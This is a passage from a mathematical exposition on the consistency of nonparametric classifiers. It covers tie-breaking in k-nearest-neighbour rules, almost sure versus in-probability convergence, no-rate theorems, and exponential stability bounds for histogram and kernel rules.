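Since the $\delta_i$ have a finite sum, the first Borel–Cantelli lemma implies that, with probability one, both conditions hold for all $i$ from some $j$ on. At size $n_i$, the $k$ smallest stored numbers then lie between $\epsilon_{i+1}$ and $\epsilon_i$. These intervals do not overlap for different $i$, so no example votes at more than one of the sizes $n_j,n_{j+1},\dots$

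Next, hold the stored numbers fixed. The labels are independent of them and of one another, so the votes at these sizes, which use disjoint sets of labels, are independent too. The vote at $n_i$ is wrong if all the selected labels are 1, and this has probability

$$p^{\lceil\ln i\rceil}=e^{-\lceil\ln i\rceil}\ge\frac{1}{e\,i}.$$

The sum over $i$ diverges, so by the second Borel–Cantelli lemma, with probability one, infinitely many votes are wrong. This is true for almost every sequence of stored numbers, so it is also true when the numbers are random. At every wrong vote the excess risk is $1-2/e\approx 0.264$. The same argument works for any $p$ from $1/e$ to $1-1/e$ except $1/2$.

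The sample sizes $n_i$ in this proof are enormous. With $\delta_i=1/i^2$, the second condition requires $\epsilon_{i+1}$ to be below roughly $1/(i^2n_i)$, and the next sample must be large enough to have several numbers below that threshold. So $n_{i+1}$ is at least about $i^2$ times $n_i$. By $i=20$ the sample size exceeds $10^{34}$, while $k$ is still 3, and $k$ grows about as fast as $\ln\ln n$.

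On the one-point space, that rate is also the borderline. Suppose that, for each $m$, $k$ is constant from $n=2^m$ to $2^{m+1}$. Over that range, the expected number of different sets of selected examples is about $1+0.69k$, and each set gives a wrong vote with probability at most $e^{-ck}$, where $c=2(p-1/2)^2$. If $k/\ln m\to\infty$, or equivalently $k/\ln\ln n\to\infty$, the sum of $(1+0.69k)e^{-ck}$ over $m$ is finite, so only finitely many wrong votes occur.

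The result depends on how often the selected labels change. If ties went to the latest examples instead, the vote would use entirely new labels after every $k$ additional examples, and $k$ would have to grow much faster:

| Examples that vote | New entries as $n$ doubles, for fixed $k$ | Growth of $k$ sufficient for almost sure convergence on one point |
|---|---|---|
| The first $k$ | none | $k\to\infty$ |
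| The $k$ with the smallest stored numbers | about $0.69k$ | $k/\ln\ln n\to\infty$ |
| The last $k$ | $n$ | $k/\ln n\to\infty$ |

In the second and third cases, no constant multiple of $\ln\ln n$ or $\ln n$ is enough, because wrong votes continue forever when $p$ is close enough to $1/2$.

The proposition covers only slowly growing $k$, so it proves less than Kumari and Pestov's preceding statement that the classifier is "never strongly universally consistent" under stored random numbers. They go on to mention faster growth as a remedy. Pestov cites the 2024 paper for the remark that strong consistency appears to be rare. The example is weak support for this general remark, because it needs an input that recurs with positive probability, a particular tie convention and a value of $k$ that hardly grows. Weak consistency is unaffected, as Collins, Kumari and Pestov (2020) prove it for random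 tie-breaking in a class of metric spaces that includes $\mathbb{R}^d$.

### A random number for the test point

A tie-breaking convention in the 1994 paper avoids the problem without making $k$ grow faster. The examples keep their stored numbers $Z_i$, and each new input gets its own number $Z$, uniform on $[0,1]$ and independent of everything else. The tied examples with the smallest $|Z_i-Z|$ vote. Breaking ties by the stored numbers alone is the same as setting $Z=0$ for every new input.

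On the one-point space, this turns the rule into an ordinary nearest-neighbour rule on the interval $[0,1]$, with the $Z_i$ as inputs. Kumari and Pestov's proposition is then about the prediction at 0. The risk depends only on that prediction if every new input has $Z=0$, but it is an average over all locations if $Z$ is uniform.

For example, with $p=1/e$, $k=3$ and $n=10{,}000$, three labels give a wrong majority with probability 0.306. With stored numbers alone, every new input gets the same prediction, so the excess risk is 0.264 with probability 0.306 and zero otherwise. With a number for the test point, different values of $Z$ select different examples, so the interval contains thousands of nearly independent votes. On almost every data set, the prediction is wrong on about 30.6% of the interval, and the excess risk is within a few thousandths of 0.081. Both conventions have the same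 mean excess risk, but only the second keeps the excess risk close to that mean.

As $k$ grows, the mean tends to zero, and the risk converges as well. Replacing one example changes the votes only for values of $Z$ near the old or new stored number, so no single example can change the average much. Devroye and colleagues use this to derive a probability bound that falls exponentially in $n$, and conclude that in $\mathbb{R}^d$ the risk converges almost surely for every distribution whenever $k\to\infty$ and $k/n\to 0$. Györfi, Pestov and colleagues (2026) report in *On k-nearest-neighbor regression in metric spaces* that the known results beyond Euclidean space mostly assume that there are no ties.

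At a fixed value $z$, the predictions need not converge. Kumari and Pestov point out that their argument still gives infinitely many wrong predictions there when $k$ grows slowly. The wrong predictions move around the interval and occupy less and less of it. Devroye and colleagues mention a similar "curiosity" for nearest-neighbour regression. If $k$ grows like $\log\log\log n$, the average error tends to zero almost surely for every distribution with bounded responses, but the estimate need not converge almost surely at individual points.

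A drawback of the 1994 convention is that the classifier may give the same input $x$ different labels, depending on $z$. Kumari and Pestov suggest taking a majority vote over all values of $z$, which they compare to combining classifiers in ensemble learning. If the majority at $x$ is wrong, at least half the values of $z$ give a wrong prediction, so the excess risk of the combined rule is at most twice the average excess risk, and strong consistency is preserved. In the example with $k=3$, the prediction is 0 on about 69% of the interval, so the combined rule predicts 0 and its risk equals the Bayes error.

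Stone's original convention needs no random numbers. Every example at the same distance as the $k$-th nearest neighbour gets an equal share of the remaining votes. If $k=5$ and three examples are strictly closer, four examples tied for the other two places get half a vote each. On the one-point space all $n$ labels count equally, so the majority is wrong with probability at most $e^{-2n(p-1/2)^2}$, however slowly $k$ grows. Devroye and colleagues note that this is not strictly a $k$-nearest-neighbour rule, since it can use more than $k$ examples. Averaging the estimate from the 1994 convention over all the random numbers gives Stone's estimate.

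One can also attach a random number to every input as an extra coordinate, so that ties have probability zero. The number contains no information about the label, so the Bayes error stays the same. But unlike the other conventions, this changes distances even without ties, and if the random coordinate varies much more than the original ones, the nearest examples in the new space may be far away in the original space.

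If $X$ has a density, ties have probability zero, so the other conventions have no effect, though the extra coordinate can still change the predictions. Ties can occur even when no input repeats. In $\mathbb{R}^4$, let $X$ be uniform on two unit circles centred at the origin, one in the plane of the first two coordinates and the other in the plane of the last two. No input recurs, but every point on one circle is at distance $\sqrt2$ from every point on the other. These ties rarely affect the vote when $k/n$ is small, because a point's nearest neighbours are then almost always on its own circle. Repeated inputs cause more trouble because their ties are at distance zero and so involve the examples that the rule must choose from.

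## What the almost sure guarantee adds when the distribution is unknown

If a rule is strongly universally consistent, then for every distribution, almost every sample path and every $\epsilon>0$, there is a sample size $N$ beyond which the excess risk $\Delta_n$ stays below $\epsilon$. The same rule must work for every distribution, but $N$ is chosen last, so it can depend on the distribution, the path and $\epsilon$.

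The exceptional paths, on which the risk does not converge to the Bayes error, also depend on the distribution. Suppose every input is the same point, so that only the labels matter. If $Y=1$ with probability 0.7, a path is good, meaning that the risk converges to the Bayes error, when the rule predicts 1 from some sample size on, whereas if the probability is 0.3, the rule must predict 0 from some sample size on. For any rule, no path is good under both distributions. Under the majority rule, for example, a path of all 0s is exceptional for the first distribution and good for the second. Strong consistency only requires that, under each distribution, the set of paths that are good for that distribution has probability one.

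The learner cannot tell from the labels which distribution applies, since any finite string of labels has positive probability under both. In this simple case, however, one sample size is enough for all distributions, up to a small probability of failure. The excess risk is above 0.1 only if the majority label in the sample is the less probable one and the probability of label 1 differs from one half by more than 0.05. By Hoeffding's inequality, an exponential bound for sums of bounded independent variables, this happens at size $k$ with probability at most $e^{-0.005k}$. Summing over all $k\ge 1{,}660$ shows that the probability of an excess risk above 0.1 at one or more of these sizes is less than 5%, whatever the distribution of the labels.

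Waudby-Smith, Larsson and Ramdas (2024), in *Distribution-uniform strong laws of large numbers*, study when the strong law holds uniformly in this sense. Abraham Wald had raised the question earlier, and in 1951 Kai Lai Chung proved a uniform law for families of distributions in which extreme values contribute uniformly little to the mean. Waudby-Smith and colleagues show that a version of this condition is both necessary and sufficient. Labels of 0 and 1 always satisfy it, but when the inputs are unrestricted, no learning rule has a uniform guarantee at any sample size.

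### Sample sizes chosen from the data

People often decide when to stop collecting data by looking at the data. The usual motivation, given by Gut (2012) in *Anscombe's Theorem*, is that a sample size fixed in advance may turn out unnecessarily large or too small for a significant conclusion.

Let $\tau_m$ be a size that the user chooses in this way, subject to $\tau_m\ge m$. If $\Delta_n\to 0$ along a path, then $\Delta_{\tau_m}\to 0$ along it too, because the chosen sizes tend to infinity. So the risk of a strongly consistent rule still converges almost surely. There is also a bound for each $m$:

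$$\mathbf{P}\{\Delta_{\tau_m}>\epsilon\}\le\mathbf{P}\Big\{\sup_{k\ge m}\Delta_k>\epsilon\Big\}.$$

The right-hand side tends to zero under strong consistency and does not depend on how the user chooses the sample size. The bound cannot be improved, because the two sides are equal when $\tau_m$ is the smallest sample size $n\ge m$ with excess risk above $\epsilon$, or $m$ if there is none. A rule is therefore strongly consistent for a distribution exactly when its excess risk at $\tau_m$ tends to zero in probability for every data-dependent choice of sample sizes $\tau_m\ge m$.

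Finding the worst choice of $\tau_m$ generally requires knowing the distribution, but for the run-of-ones rule it requires only the labels. That rule predicts 1 everywhere when the last $\lfloor\log_2 n\rfloor$ labels are all 1. Under the earlier distribution, the labels are fair coin tosses determined by the input. A user who stops at the first sample size $n \ge m$ with such a run will stop with probability one, because infinitely many runs occur, and the risk is then exactly $1/2$, however large $m$ is. At the fixed size $m$, the probability of a run is below $2/m$. A user who starts at $2^{20}$ examples and gives up at $2^{22}$ still sees a run with probability about 0.63.

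Gut (2014), in *On convergence of randomly indexed sequences*, considers the general case of a sequence evaluated at a random index. If the sequence converges almost surely and the index tends to infinity only in probability, the sequence at that index converges in probability. If the sequence converges only in probability, this can fail even when the index tends to infinity almost surely. Richter gave the first counterexample in 1965, and Gut constructs a more natural one from the St. Petersburg game, a gamble with an infinite expected payoff.

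Weak consistency can be enough if the data have little influence on the sample size. Anscombe's theorem applies when the ratio of the chosen size to a preset size tends to one in probability and the sequence is unlikely to change much between nearby sizes. The run-of-ones rule meets the second condition. A user who can stop anywhere between $n$ and $1.01n$ finds a run there with probability at most about 1%, so weak consistency still holds if the chosen size is within a vanishing percentage of a preset size.

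Strong consistency does not protect a user who sets no minimum sample size and stops as soon as the results look good. The user may stop at a very small sample size, where a limit theorem gives no guarantee about the risk.

### No guarantee at a fixed sample size

For any learning rule, any $n$ and any $\epsilon>0$, there is a distribution with $L^*=0$ and

$$\mathbf{E}L_n\ge\tfrac12-\epsilon.$$

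Devroye and colleagues credit this theorem to a 1982 paper by Devroye and prove it with random labels. Let $X$ be uniform on $\{1,\dots,K\}$, and toss a fair coin once for each of the $K$ points to fix its label. The label is then a function of the input, so $L^*=0$ however the coins fall. A new input is absent from the data with probability $(1-1/K)^n$. In that case the data contain no information about its label, and any prediction is wrong with probability $1/2$. Averaged over the coin tosses, the expected risk is therefore at least

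$$\tfrac12\Big(1-\frac1K\Big)^n.$$

At least one labelling is as bad as the average, and that labelling gives the required distribution when $K$ is large enough. With 100 million examples, about five billion points are enough for an expected risk of 0.49.

The bad distribution depends on $n$, so the theorem doesn't contradict universal consistency. If $K$ stays fixed, a rule that memorises the labels has expected risk at most $(1-1/K)^n$, which tends to zero exponentially fast.

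Devroye and Lugosi (1995) prove a similar lower bound for any class of classifiers with infinite VC dimension. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of points that the class can label in every possible way, and it is infinite if such sets can be arbitrarily large.

### No rate for all distributions

A bad distribution that changes with $n$ leaves room for a bound such as $\mathbf{E}L_n-L^*\le c/n$, with a constant $c$ that depends on the distribution. A second theorem excludes this and every other rate. Let $a_1\ge a_2\ge\dots$ be positive numbers that tend to zero, with $a_1\le 1/16$. For every learning rule, there is one distribution with $L^*=0$ and

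$$\mathbf{E}L_n\ge a_n\quad\text{for all }n.$$

The theorem also rules out rate bounds whose constants depend on the distribution. For a proposed decreasing rate $r_n$, let $a_n$ be a small multiple of $\sqrt{r_n}$. Then $a_n$ eventually exceeds $c\,r_n$ for every constant $c$.

Cover proved a weaker result in 1968, in which the inequality holds only at infinitely many $n$ and for sequences such as $n^{-\delta}$. Devroye (1982), in *Any Discrimination Rule Can Have an Arbitrarily Bad Probability of Error*, extended it to arbitrarily slow sequences, still only at infinitely many $n$. The version for all $n$ is in the book by Devroye and colleagues.

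The proof again fixes labels by coin tosses, now for all positive integers. Suppose, for instance, that $\mathbf{P}\{X>n\}=1/\log_2(n+2)$. A sample of a million contains at most a million different integers, so at least 5% of the probability lies on integers outside the sample. Any rule mislabels half of this probability on average, so its expected risk is at least 2.5%. Halving this bound requires squaring the sample size, to $10^{12}$.

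For a general sequence $a_n$, the proof chooses decreasing probabilities $p_i=\mathbf{P}\{X=i\}$ such that

$$\sum_{i>n}p_i\ge\max(8a_n,\;32\,n\,p_{n+1}).$$

The probability of the unseen integers is smallest when the data contain exactly the integers from 1 to $n$. Even then it is at least $8a_n$, so the average risk is at least $4a_n$. The second term in the maximum ensures that no unseen integer carries more than $1/(32n)$ of the remaining probability, so the rule cannot do well by guessing a few important labels correctly. An exponential form of Markov's inequality then gives

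$$\mathbf{P}\{L_n<2a_n\}\le e^{-2n}.$$

These bounds add up to $1/(e^2-1)$, about 0.157, so with probability above 0.84 the risk is at least $2a_n$ at all sample sizes simultaneously. This probability is over both the coin tosses and the data, so for at least one labelling the probability over the data alone is above 0.84. For that labelling, $\mathbf{E}L_n\ge 0.84\cdot 2a_n>a_n$.

The first Borel–Cantelli lemma also shows that, for almost every labelling, almost every sample path has $L_n\ge 2a_n$ from some sample size on. So the slow rate in the theorem is not caused by a few unlucky samples raising the mean. A rule that memorises labels is still strongly consistent for these distributions, because every integer eventually appears in the data.

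Assumptions about $X$ alone don't guarantee a convergence rate. In exercises, Devroye and colleagues extend both theorems to inputs uniform on $[0,1)$, even when the regression function is infinitely differentiable. A rate requires stronger assumptions about the regression function, and they note that training data cannot show whether such assumptions hold.

### Why small expected risks cannot prove strong consistency

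One way to prove almost sure convergence is to bound the expected excess risk, apply Markov's inequality and use the first Borel–Cantelli lemma:

$$\sum_n\mathbf{P}\{\Delta_n>\epsilon\}\le\frac1\epsilon\sum_n\mathbf{E}\Delta_n.$$

This proves something only if the sum on the right is finite. The slow-rate theorem with $a_n=1/(16n)$ shows that, for every rule, the sum is infinite under some distribution.

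The argument also fails if one checks the risk only at sparse sizes $n_1<n_2<\dots$ fixed in advance. Let $a_n=1/(16k)$ for $n_{k-1}<n\le n_k$, with $n_0=0$. Some distribution then has $\mathbf{E}L_{n_k}\ge 1/(16k)$ for every $k$, so the sum of these expectations is infinite. Using higher moments does not help, because $\mathbf{E}\Delta_n^q\ge(\mathbf{E}\Delta_n)^q$ for $q\ge1$, and if $a_{n_k}$ decreases like $1/\ln k$, the sum of $a_{n_k}^q$ over $k$ is infinite for every such $q$.

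Complete convergence can still hold. If the excess risk were exactly $1/\ln n$ on every path, its sum over $n$ would be infinite, but for each $\epsilon > 0$ it would exceed $\epsilon$ at only finitely many sample sizes. Markov's inequality uses only the mean, so it gives the same bound whether that mean comes from a small excess on every data set or a large excess on a few.

It is therefore better to separate the mean from the fluctuation around it:

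$$L_n-L^*=(L_n-\mathbf{E}L_n)+(\mathbf{E}L_n-L^*).$$

The last bracket is not random and tends to zero by weak consistency. Its rate of convergence doesn't matter. It remains to show that, for every $\epsilon>0$, the probabilities of a fluctuation larger than $\epsilon$ have a finite sum. For the standard local voting rules, exponential bounds on the fluctuation of a related average error hold for every distribution, even where the mean converges very slowly.

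### Rates for a fixed distribution

Better rates are possible if the labels follow a classifier from a class with finite VC dimension $V$. Antos and Lugosi (1998), in *Strong Minimax Lower Bounds for Learning*, recall that some rule then has $\mathbf{E}L_n\le V/n$ for every such distribution, and that no rule can improve on this uniformly by more than a constant factor. But the distribution that is hardest at one sample size may be easy at larger ones.

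In a finite class, for example, a rule can choose any member that makes no errors on the data. If $e$ is the smallest positive error among the members, the probability that a member with positive error fits all $n$ examples is at most $(1-e)^n$ times the size of the class. The expected risk therefore decreases exponentially under each distribution, at a rate that depends on $e$. The expected risk can also decrease exponentially in a class with infinite VC dimension, such as the functions that label only finitely many points 1, if the rule predicts 1 exactly at the points already seen with that label.

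For many geometric classes, however, the slower rate holds even for one fixed distribution. Suppose the inputs lie in $k$ separate copies of $[0,1]$, and the label on each copy is 1 up to an unknown endpoint. Antos and Lugosi prove that for every rule there is a choice of endpoints such that, for any $\epsilon>0$, $\mathbf{E}L_n>(1-\epsilon)k/(2n)$ at infinitely many $n$. They obtain similar bounds for half-spaces, balls and some neural networks. *Fine-Grained Distribution-Dependent Learning Curves* (Bousquet, 2022) studies their question of which classes have such a lower bound for a fixed distribution.

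*A Theory of Universal Learning* (Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues, 2020) classifies the rates $R$ for which some rule satisfies $\mathbf{E}L_n\le C\,R(cn)$ under every distribution for which the class contains classifiers with error arbitrarily close to zero, where $C$ and $c$ can depend on the distribution. Apart from trivial classes, the optimal rate is always $e^{-n}$, $1/n$ or arbitrarily slow. Finite classes have the exponential rate, thresholds on the real line have rate $1/n$, and the class of all measurable classifiers requires arbitrarily slow rates.

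*A Theory of Universal Agnostic Learning* (Hanneke and Moran, 2026) drops the assumption of a near-perfect fit and compares the rule's risk with the lowest risk in the class. *Universal Rates of Empirical Risk Minimization* (Hanneke and Xu, 2024) and *Universal rates of ERM for agnostic learning* (Hanneke and Xu, 2025) study rules that choose a member of the class with the fewest errors on the data.

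| Source | Learning rule | Distributions | Possible rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bousquet and colleagues | best possible | near-perfect fit | $e^{-n}$, $1/n$, arbitrarily slow |
| Hanneke and Xu (2024) | fewest training errors | near-perfect fit | $e^{-n}$, $1/n$, $(\log n)/n$, arbitrarily slow |
| Hanneke and Moran | best possible | all | $e^{-n}$, $e^{-o(n)}$, $o(n^{-1/2})$, arbitrarily slow |
| Hanneke and Xu (2025) | fewest training errors | all | $e^{-n}$, $o(n^{-1/2})$, arbitrarily slow |

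Here $e^{-o(n)}$ means a rule can come as close to an exponential rate as desired without reaching it, and $o(n^{-1/2})$ means the excess shrinks faster than $1/\sqrt n$. *Reconciling Universal and Uniform Learning with Q-Aggregation* (2026) extends exponential rates of this type to regression and notes that the constants "may, and must, depend on the distribution".

The Markov argument works when the fit is near-perfect and the expected risk falls at a rate of $e^{-n}$ or $1/n$. At the rate $e^{-n}$, the expected risks have a finite sum. At the rate $1/n$, the expected risks at sizes $2,4,8,\dots$ have a finite sum, so a rule that retrains only at these sizes converges almost surely. For the class of all classifiers, the slow-rate theorem rules out any such retraining schedule.

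### Is a limit without a rate useful?

*Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, 2026) discusses a textbook by Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, who see little value in consistency because the user has no control over the speed of convergence. Their example is a rule called Memorize, which outputs the stored label for every input in the data and 0 for every other input. Memorize is universally consistent on a countable set of inputs, though it never generalises from one input to another. They write that this "raises doubt about the usefulness of consistency guarantees".

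Some prefer guarantees in which the required sample size depends only on the desired accuracy and confidence. These guarantees compare the rule's risk with that of the best classifier in a class of finite VC dimension, which may be far above the Bayes error. No such guarantee is possible for the class of all classifiers on an infinite set of inputs.

The example is also a weaker objection than it seems. No rule can generalise on the integers with random labels, so Memorize does no worse on average than a more sophisticated rule. With continuous inputs, such a rule can have risk 1 at every sample size, as in an earlier example, so universal consistency in $\mathbb{R}^d$ excludes it.

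Sterkenburg mentions the reply that consistency can serve as a "sanity check", necessary but not sufficient to justify a rule, and leaves the matter open. The reply is reasonable because consistency excludes some permanent failures. Weak consistency excludes rules whose risk stays above the Bayes error forever, as that of the nearest-neighbour rule with $k=1$ can. Only strong consistency excludes the run-of-ones rule, whose failures recur forever. Neither form determines how many examples a user needs to collect.

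A user can estimate the risk of the current classifier. By Hoeffding's inequality, the error rate on about 18,500 fresh test examples is within 0.01 of the risk with probability at least 95%, whatever the distribution. The excess risk is harder to determine because the Bayes error is unknown. Suppose the inputs are uniform on $10^{11}$ points and a user has 20,000 examples, including those for testing. The Bayes error is 0 if a single coin toss fixes each point's label permanently, but $1/2$ if every example gets a fresh toss. The user could distinguish these cases only if an input repeated, which has a probability of about 0.2%. In either case the test error will be close to 50%, and the user cannot tell whether more data would help.

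## Proofs by stability: histogram, nearest neighbour and kernel rules

The standard proofs of strong universal consistency apply the split into mean and fluctuation to the estimated regression function instead of the risk. Let

$$J_n=\int|\eta(x)-\eta_n(x)|\,\mu(dx)$$

be the integrated error of an estimate $\eta_n$. By the plug-in inequality, the excess risk is at most $2J_n$, so the rule is strongly consistent if $J_n$ tends to zero almost surely. The mean $\mathbf{E}J_n$ tends to zero by arguments like Stone's. The fluctuation $J_n-\mathbf{E}J_n$ is exponentially small in $n$ for every distribution, because no single example has much influence on the integrated error.

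The risk lacks this stability. Suppose every input is the same point and $Y=1$ with probability 0.7. If 51 of 101 examples have label 1, the majority rule has risk 0.3. Changing one of those labels to 0 reverses the majority and raises the risk to 0.7. The estimate of $\eta$, the share of 1s, changes by only $1/101$.

### The bounded differences inequality

Let $X_1,\dots,X_n$ be independent, and let $f$ be a function of them whose value changes by at most $c_i$ when the $i$-th argument changes and the others stay fixed. The bounded differences inequality, which McDiarmid published in 1989, is

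$$\mathbf{P}\{f-\mathbf{E}f\ge t\}\le\exp\Big(-\frac{2t^2}{\sum_i c_i^2}\Big)\quad\text{for every }t>0.$$

The same bound holds for deviations below the mean. If every $c_i$ equals $c/n$, the right-hand side is $e^{-2nt^2/c^2}$. For the fraction of heads in $n$ coin tosses, $c=1$ and the result is Hoeffding's inequality. But $f$ need not be an average or have a convenient formula, and the bound does not depend on the distribution of the $X_i$.

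The proof in the book by Devroye and colleagues reveals the variables one at a time. Let $M_k$ be the expected value of $f$ given $X_1,\dots,X_k$, so that $M_0=\mathbf{E}f$ and $M_n=f$. The increments $V_k=M_k-M_{k-1}$ add up to $f-\mathbf{E}f$. Each has mean zero given the earlier variables, which makes $M_0,M_1,\dots$ a martingale. The rest takes three steps:

1. Given $X_1,\dots,X_{k-1}$, the increment $V_k$ lies in an interval of length at most $c_k$. The later variables are independent of $X_k$, so a different value of $X_k$ shifts the average over them by at most $c_k$.
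2. A variable $V$ with mean zero in an interval of length $c$ satisfies $\mathbf{E}e^{sV}\le e^{s^2c^2/8}$ for every $s>0$. Applying this to $V_n$, then $V_{n-1}$ and so on gives $\mathbf{E}e^{s(f-\mathbf{E}f)}\le e^{s^2\sum c_i^2/8}$.
3. By Markov's inequality, $\mathbf{P}\{f-\mathbf{E}f\ge t\}\le e^{-st+s^2\sum c_i^2/8}$. The choice $s=4t/\sum c_i^2$ minimises the right-hand side and gives the result.

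The fluctuation converges completely if $\sum_i c_i^2$ tends to zero faster than $1/\log n$, because the bound is then eventually below $n^{-2}$ for every $t$. The run-of-ones rule does not meet this condition. It can be written as an estimate that equals 1 everywhere after a run and equals the histogram estimate otherwise. In the earlier example with fair labels, any one of the last $\log_2 n$ labels can complete or break a run and so change the integrated error by about $1/2$. The sum of squares is then about $(\log_2 n)/4$, which grows with $n$, so the inequality gives no useful bound.

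### The histogram rule

For the cubic histogram rule with $h_n\to0$ and $nh_n^d\to\infty$, Devroye and colleagues prove that for every distribution and every $\epsilon>0$ there is a sample size $n_0$ such that

$$\mathbf{P}\{L_n-L^*>\epsilon\}\le 2e^{-n\epsilon^2/32}\quad\text{for all }n>n_0.$$

The theorem is attributed essentially to a 1983 paper by Devroye and Györfi. For every ε > 0, the probabilities that the risk exceeds the Bayes error by more than ε have a finite sum over all sample sizes, so the risk converges to the Bayes error completely, and therefore almost surely.

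Let $A_n(x)$ be the cell that contains $x$. The proof uses the estimate

$$\eta_n^*(x)=\frac{\#\{i: X_i\in A_n(x),\,Y_i=1\}}{n\,\mu(A_n(x))}$$

and a similar estimate of $1-\eta(x)$ from the examples with label 0. As noted earlier, the common divisor leaves the vote unchanged, and the excess risk is at most the sum of the two integrated errors. If the excess risk exceeds $\epsilon$, one of these errors exceeds $\epsilon/2$. It is therefore enough to show that each does so with probability at most $e^{-n\epsilon^2/32}$, and this is where the factor 2 in the theorem comes from. The argument is the same for both labels.

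To measure the influence of one example, replace $(x_i,y_i)$ by another pair. The estimate changes only on the cell that held the old input and the cell that holds the new one. On a cell $A$ it changes by at most $1/(n\mu(A))$, and integrating this over $A$ gives $1/n$. The mass of the cell cancels. In a cell with little mass the estimate may change a lot, but few inputs lie there. With two cells affected, the integrated error changes by at most $2/n$. The sum of the squared bounds is $4/n$, so

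$$\mathbf{P}\{J_n-\mathbf{E}J_n\ge t\}\le e^{-nt^2/2}.$$

This holds at every sample size, for every distribution and for every cell width.

It remains to show that $\mathbf{E}J_n<\epsilon/4$ for large $n$, which is the only part that uses the conditions on $h_n$. As in Stone's proof, choose a continuous function $r$ that vanishes outside a bounded set and differs from $\eta$ by less than $\epsilon/16$ on average. The path from $\eta$ to $\eta_n^*$ then has four pieces:

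1. The difference between $\eta$ and $r$ is less than $\epsilon/16$ by the choice of $r$.
2. The difference between $r$ and its average over each cell is at most $\epsilon/16$ once the cells are small enough, because $r$ is uniformly continuous.
3. The difference between the cell averages of $r$ and those of $\eta$ is less than $\epsilon/16$, because averaging cannot increase the integrated difference.
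4. The difference between the cell averages of $\eta$ and $\eta_n^*$ is random. The share of examples that have label 1 and lie in $A$ has standard deviation at most $\sqrt{\mu(A)/n}$. If $m_n$ cells meet a large ball around the origin, these standard deviations add up to at most $\sqrt{m_n/n}$. Inputs outside the ball add at most twice their probability.

The number $m_n$ grows like $1/h_n^d$, so $\sqrt{m_n/n}$ tends to zero when $nh_n^d\to\infty$. With 10,000 examples in the unit square and $h_n=0.1$, the square root is 0.1. In the ten-dimensional unit cube, the same $n$ and $h_n$ give 1,000, which does not restrict the error.

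Once the mean is below $\epsilon/4$, the integrated error can exceed $\epsilon/2$ only if it exceeds its mean by more than $\epsilon/4$. Putting $t=\epsilon/4$ in the exponential bound gives $e^{-n\epsilon^2/32}$ and completes the proof.

Dividing by the number of examples in the cell, instead of by $n\mu(A_n(x))$, would give the actual share of 1s among them. But a cell with a large mass may contain only one example, and changing that example's label would then change the estimate by 1 on the whole cell. Such samples are unlikely, but the bounded differences inequality requires a bound on the change for every possible data set.

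The $2/n$ bound does not depend on the shape of the cells. In an exercise, Devroye and colleagues extend the theorem to any partitions fixed in advance for which, within every ball around the origin, the largest cell diameter and the number of cells divided by $n$ both tend to zero. If the data determine the cells, however, the calculation no longer applies, because one example can move a boundary and affect many inputs.

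Another of their exercises divides the plane into rings of width $h$ around the origin. The rings get thinner, but their diameters do not shrink. Let the inputs be uniform on the unit disc, with label 1 on the right half and 0 on the left. Each ring is half 1s and half 0s, so the risk is $1/2$ at every sample size, although $L^*=0$. The fluctuation of the integrated error is still exponentially small, and the error converges almost surely to $1/2$, because stability keeps the error near its mean but does not determine the mean's limit.

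### An exponential bound with an unknown starting point

For $\epsilon=0.1$ and $n=100{,}000$, the exponent $n\epsilon^2/32$ is 31.25, and the theorem's bound is about $5.4\cdot10^{-14}$. Summing the bounds over all $n\ge 100{,}000$ shows that the probability of the excess risk exceeding 0.1 at any of these sample sizes is less than $2\cdot10^{-10}$. Both figures hold only if $n_0$ is below 100,000, which a user who does not know the distribution cannot check.

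For some distributions it is certainly larger. Let the inputs be uniform on five million equally spaced points in $[0,1]$, and fix each point's label by a coin toss, so that $L^*=0$. By the theorem on fixed sample sizes in the previous section, some labelling gives an expected risk of at least 0.49 at $n=100{,}000$. Since the risk never exceeds 1, it is above 0.1 with probability at least 0.39. Devroye and colleagues warn that their inequality depends on the distribution "in a surreptitious way", through $n_0$.

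Only the bound on the fluctuation is a finite-sample guarantee. At $n=100{,}000$, the integrated error exceeds its mean by at least 0.01 with probability at most $e^{-5}$, about 0.7%, whatever the distribution. But the mean is unknown. If a histogram divides the five million points into 1,000 cells, each contains 5,000 points and about 100 examples. For a typical labelling, the estimate is then close to $1/2$ everywhere and the integrated error is also close to $1/2$, so the bound guarantees only that the error is reliably near that value.

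An assumption about $\eta$ can make $n_0$ explicit. Suppose the inputs lie in $[0,1]$ and $\eta$ has slope at most 1. The cell averages of $\eta$ then differ from $\eta$ by at most $h$, and the random part of the mean is at most $1/\sqrt{nh}$. With the best choice of $h$, their sum falls to $\epsilon/4=0.025$ at about 432,000 examples, with 120 cells. At that sample size the exponential factor is $e^{-135}$, so even for such a smooth regression function, the mean almost entirely determines how much data the proof needs.

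The constant 32 is also somewhat arbitrary. The proof splits $\epsilon/2$ equally between the mean and the fluctuation. If the mean gets a smaller share, 32 can be replaced by any number above 8, but this requires a larger $n_0$.

### Kernel rules

A kernel rule has no fixed cells, so each input has its own neighbourhood. For the kernel that is 1 on the unit ball and 0 outside it, the analogue of $\eta_n^*$ divides the number of 1s within distance $h$ of $x$ by $n\mu(S_{x,h})$, where $S_{x,h}$ is the ball of radius $h$ around $x$. An example at $y$ affects every $x$ in $S_{y,h}$, and its total influence is

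$$\frac1n\int_{S_{y,h}}\frac{\mu(dx)}{\mu(S_{x,h})}.$$

The masses no longer cancel exactly, because the divisor varies with $x$. Suppose nearly half the inputs equal $-h$, nearly half equal $h$, and a few equal 0. The neighbourhoods of $-h$ and $h$ each contain about half the mass, so an example at 0 has an influence of about $1/n$ at each of these two points. Its total influence is about $2/n$, twice that of an example in a histogram cell.

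A covering argument limits this effect for every distribution. We can cover $S_{y,h}$ with $\beta_d$ balls of radius $h/2$, where $\beta_d$ depends only on the dimension $d$. If $x$ lies in one of these small balls, $S_{x,h}$ contains that whole ball, so $\mu(S_{x,h})$ is at least the ball's mass. The integral over each small ball is therefore at most 1, and the whole integral is at most $\beta_d$. On the line, $\beta_d$ is 2, and the example above nearly attains this bound. In every dimension, $\beta_d$ is at most $4^d$.

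Replacing one example thus changes the integrated error by at most $2\beta_d/n$, and the rest of the proof follows the histogram case. Devroye and colleagues obtain

$$\mathbf{P}\{L_n-L^*>\epsilon\}\le2e^{-n\epsilon^2/(32\rho^2)}\quad\text{for all }n>n_0,$$

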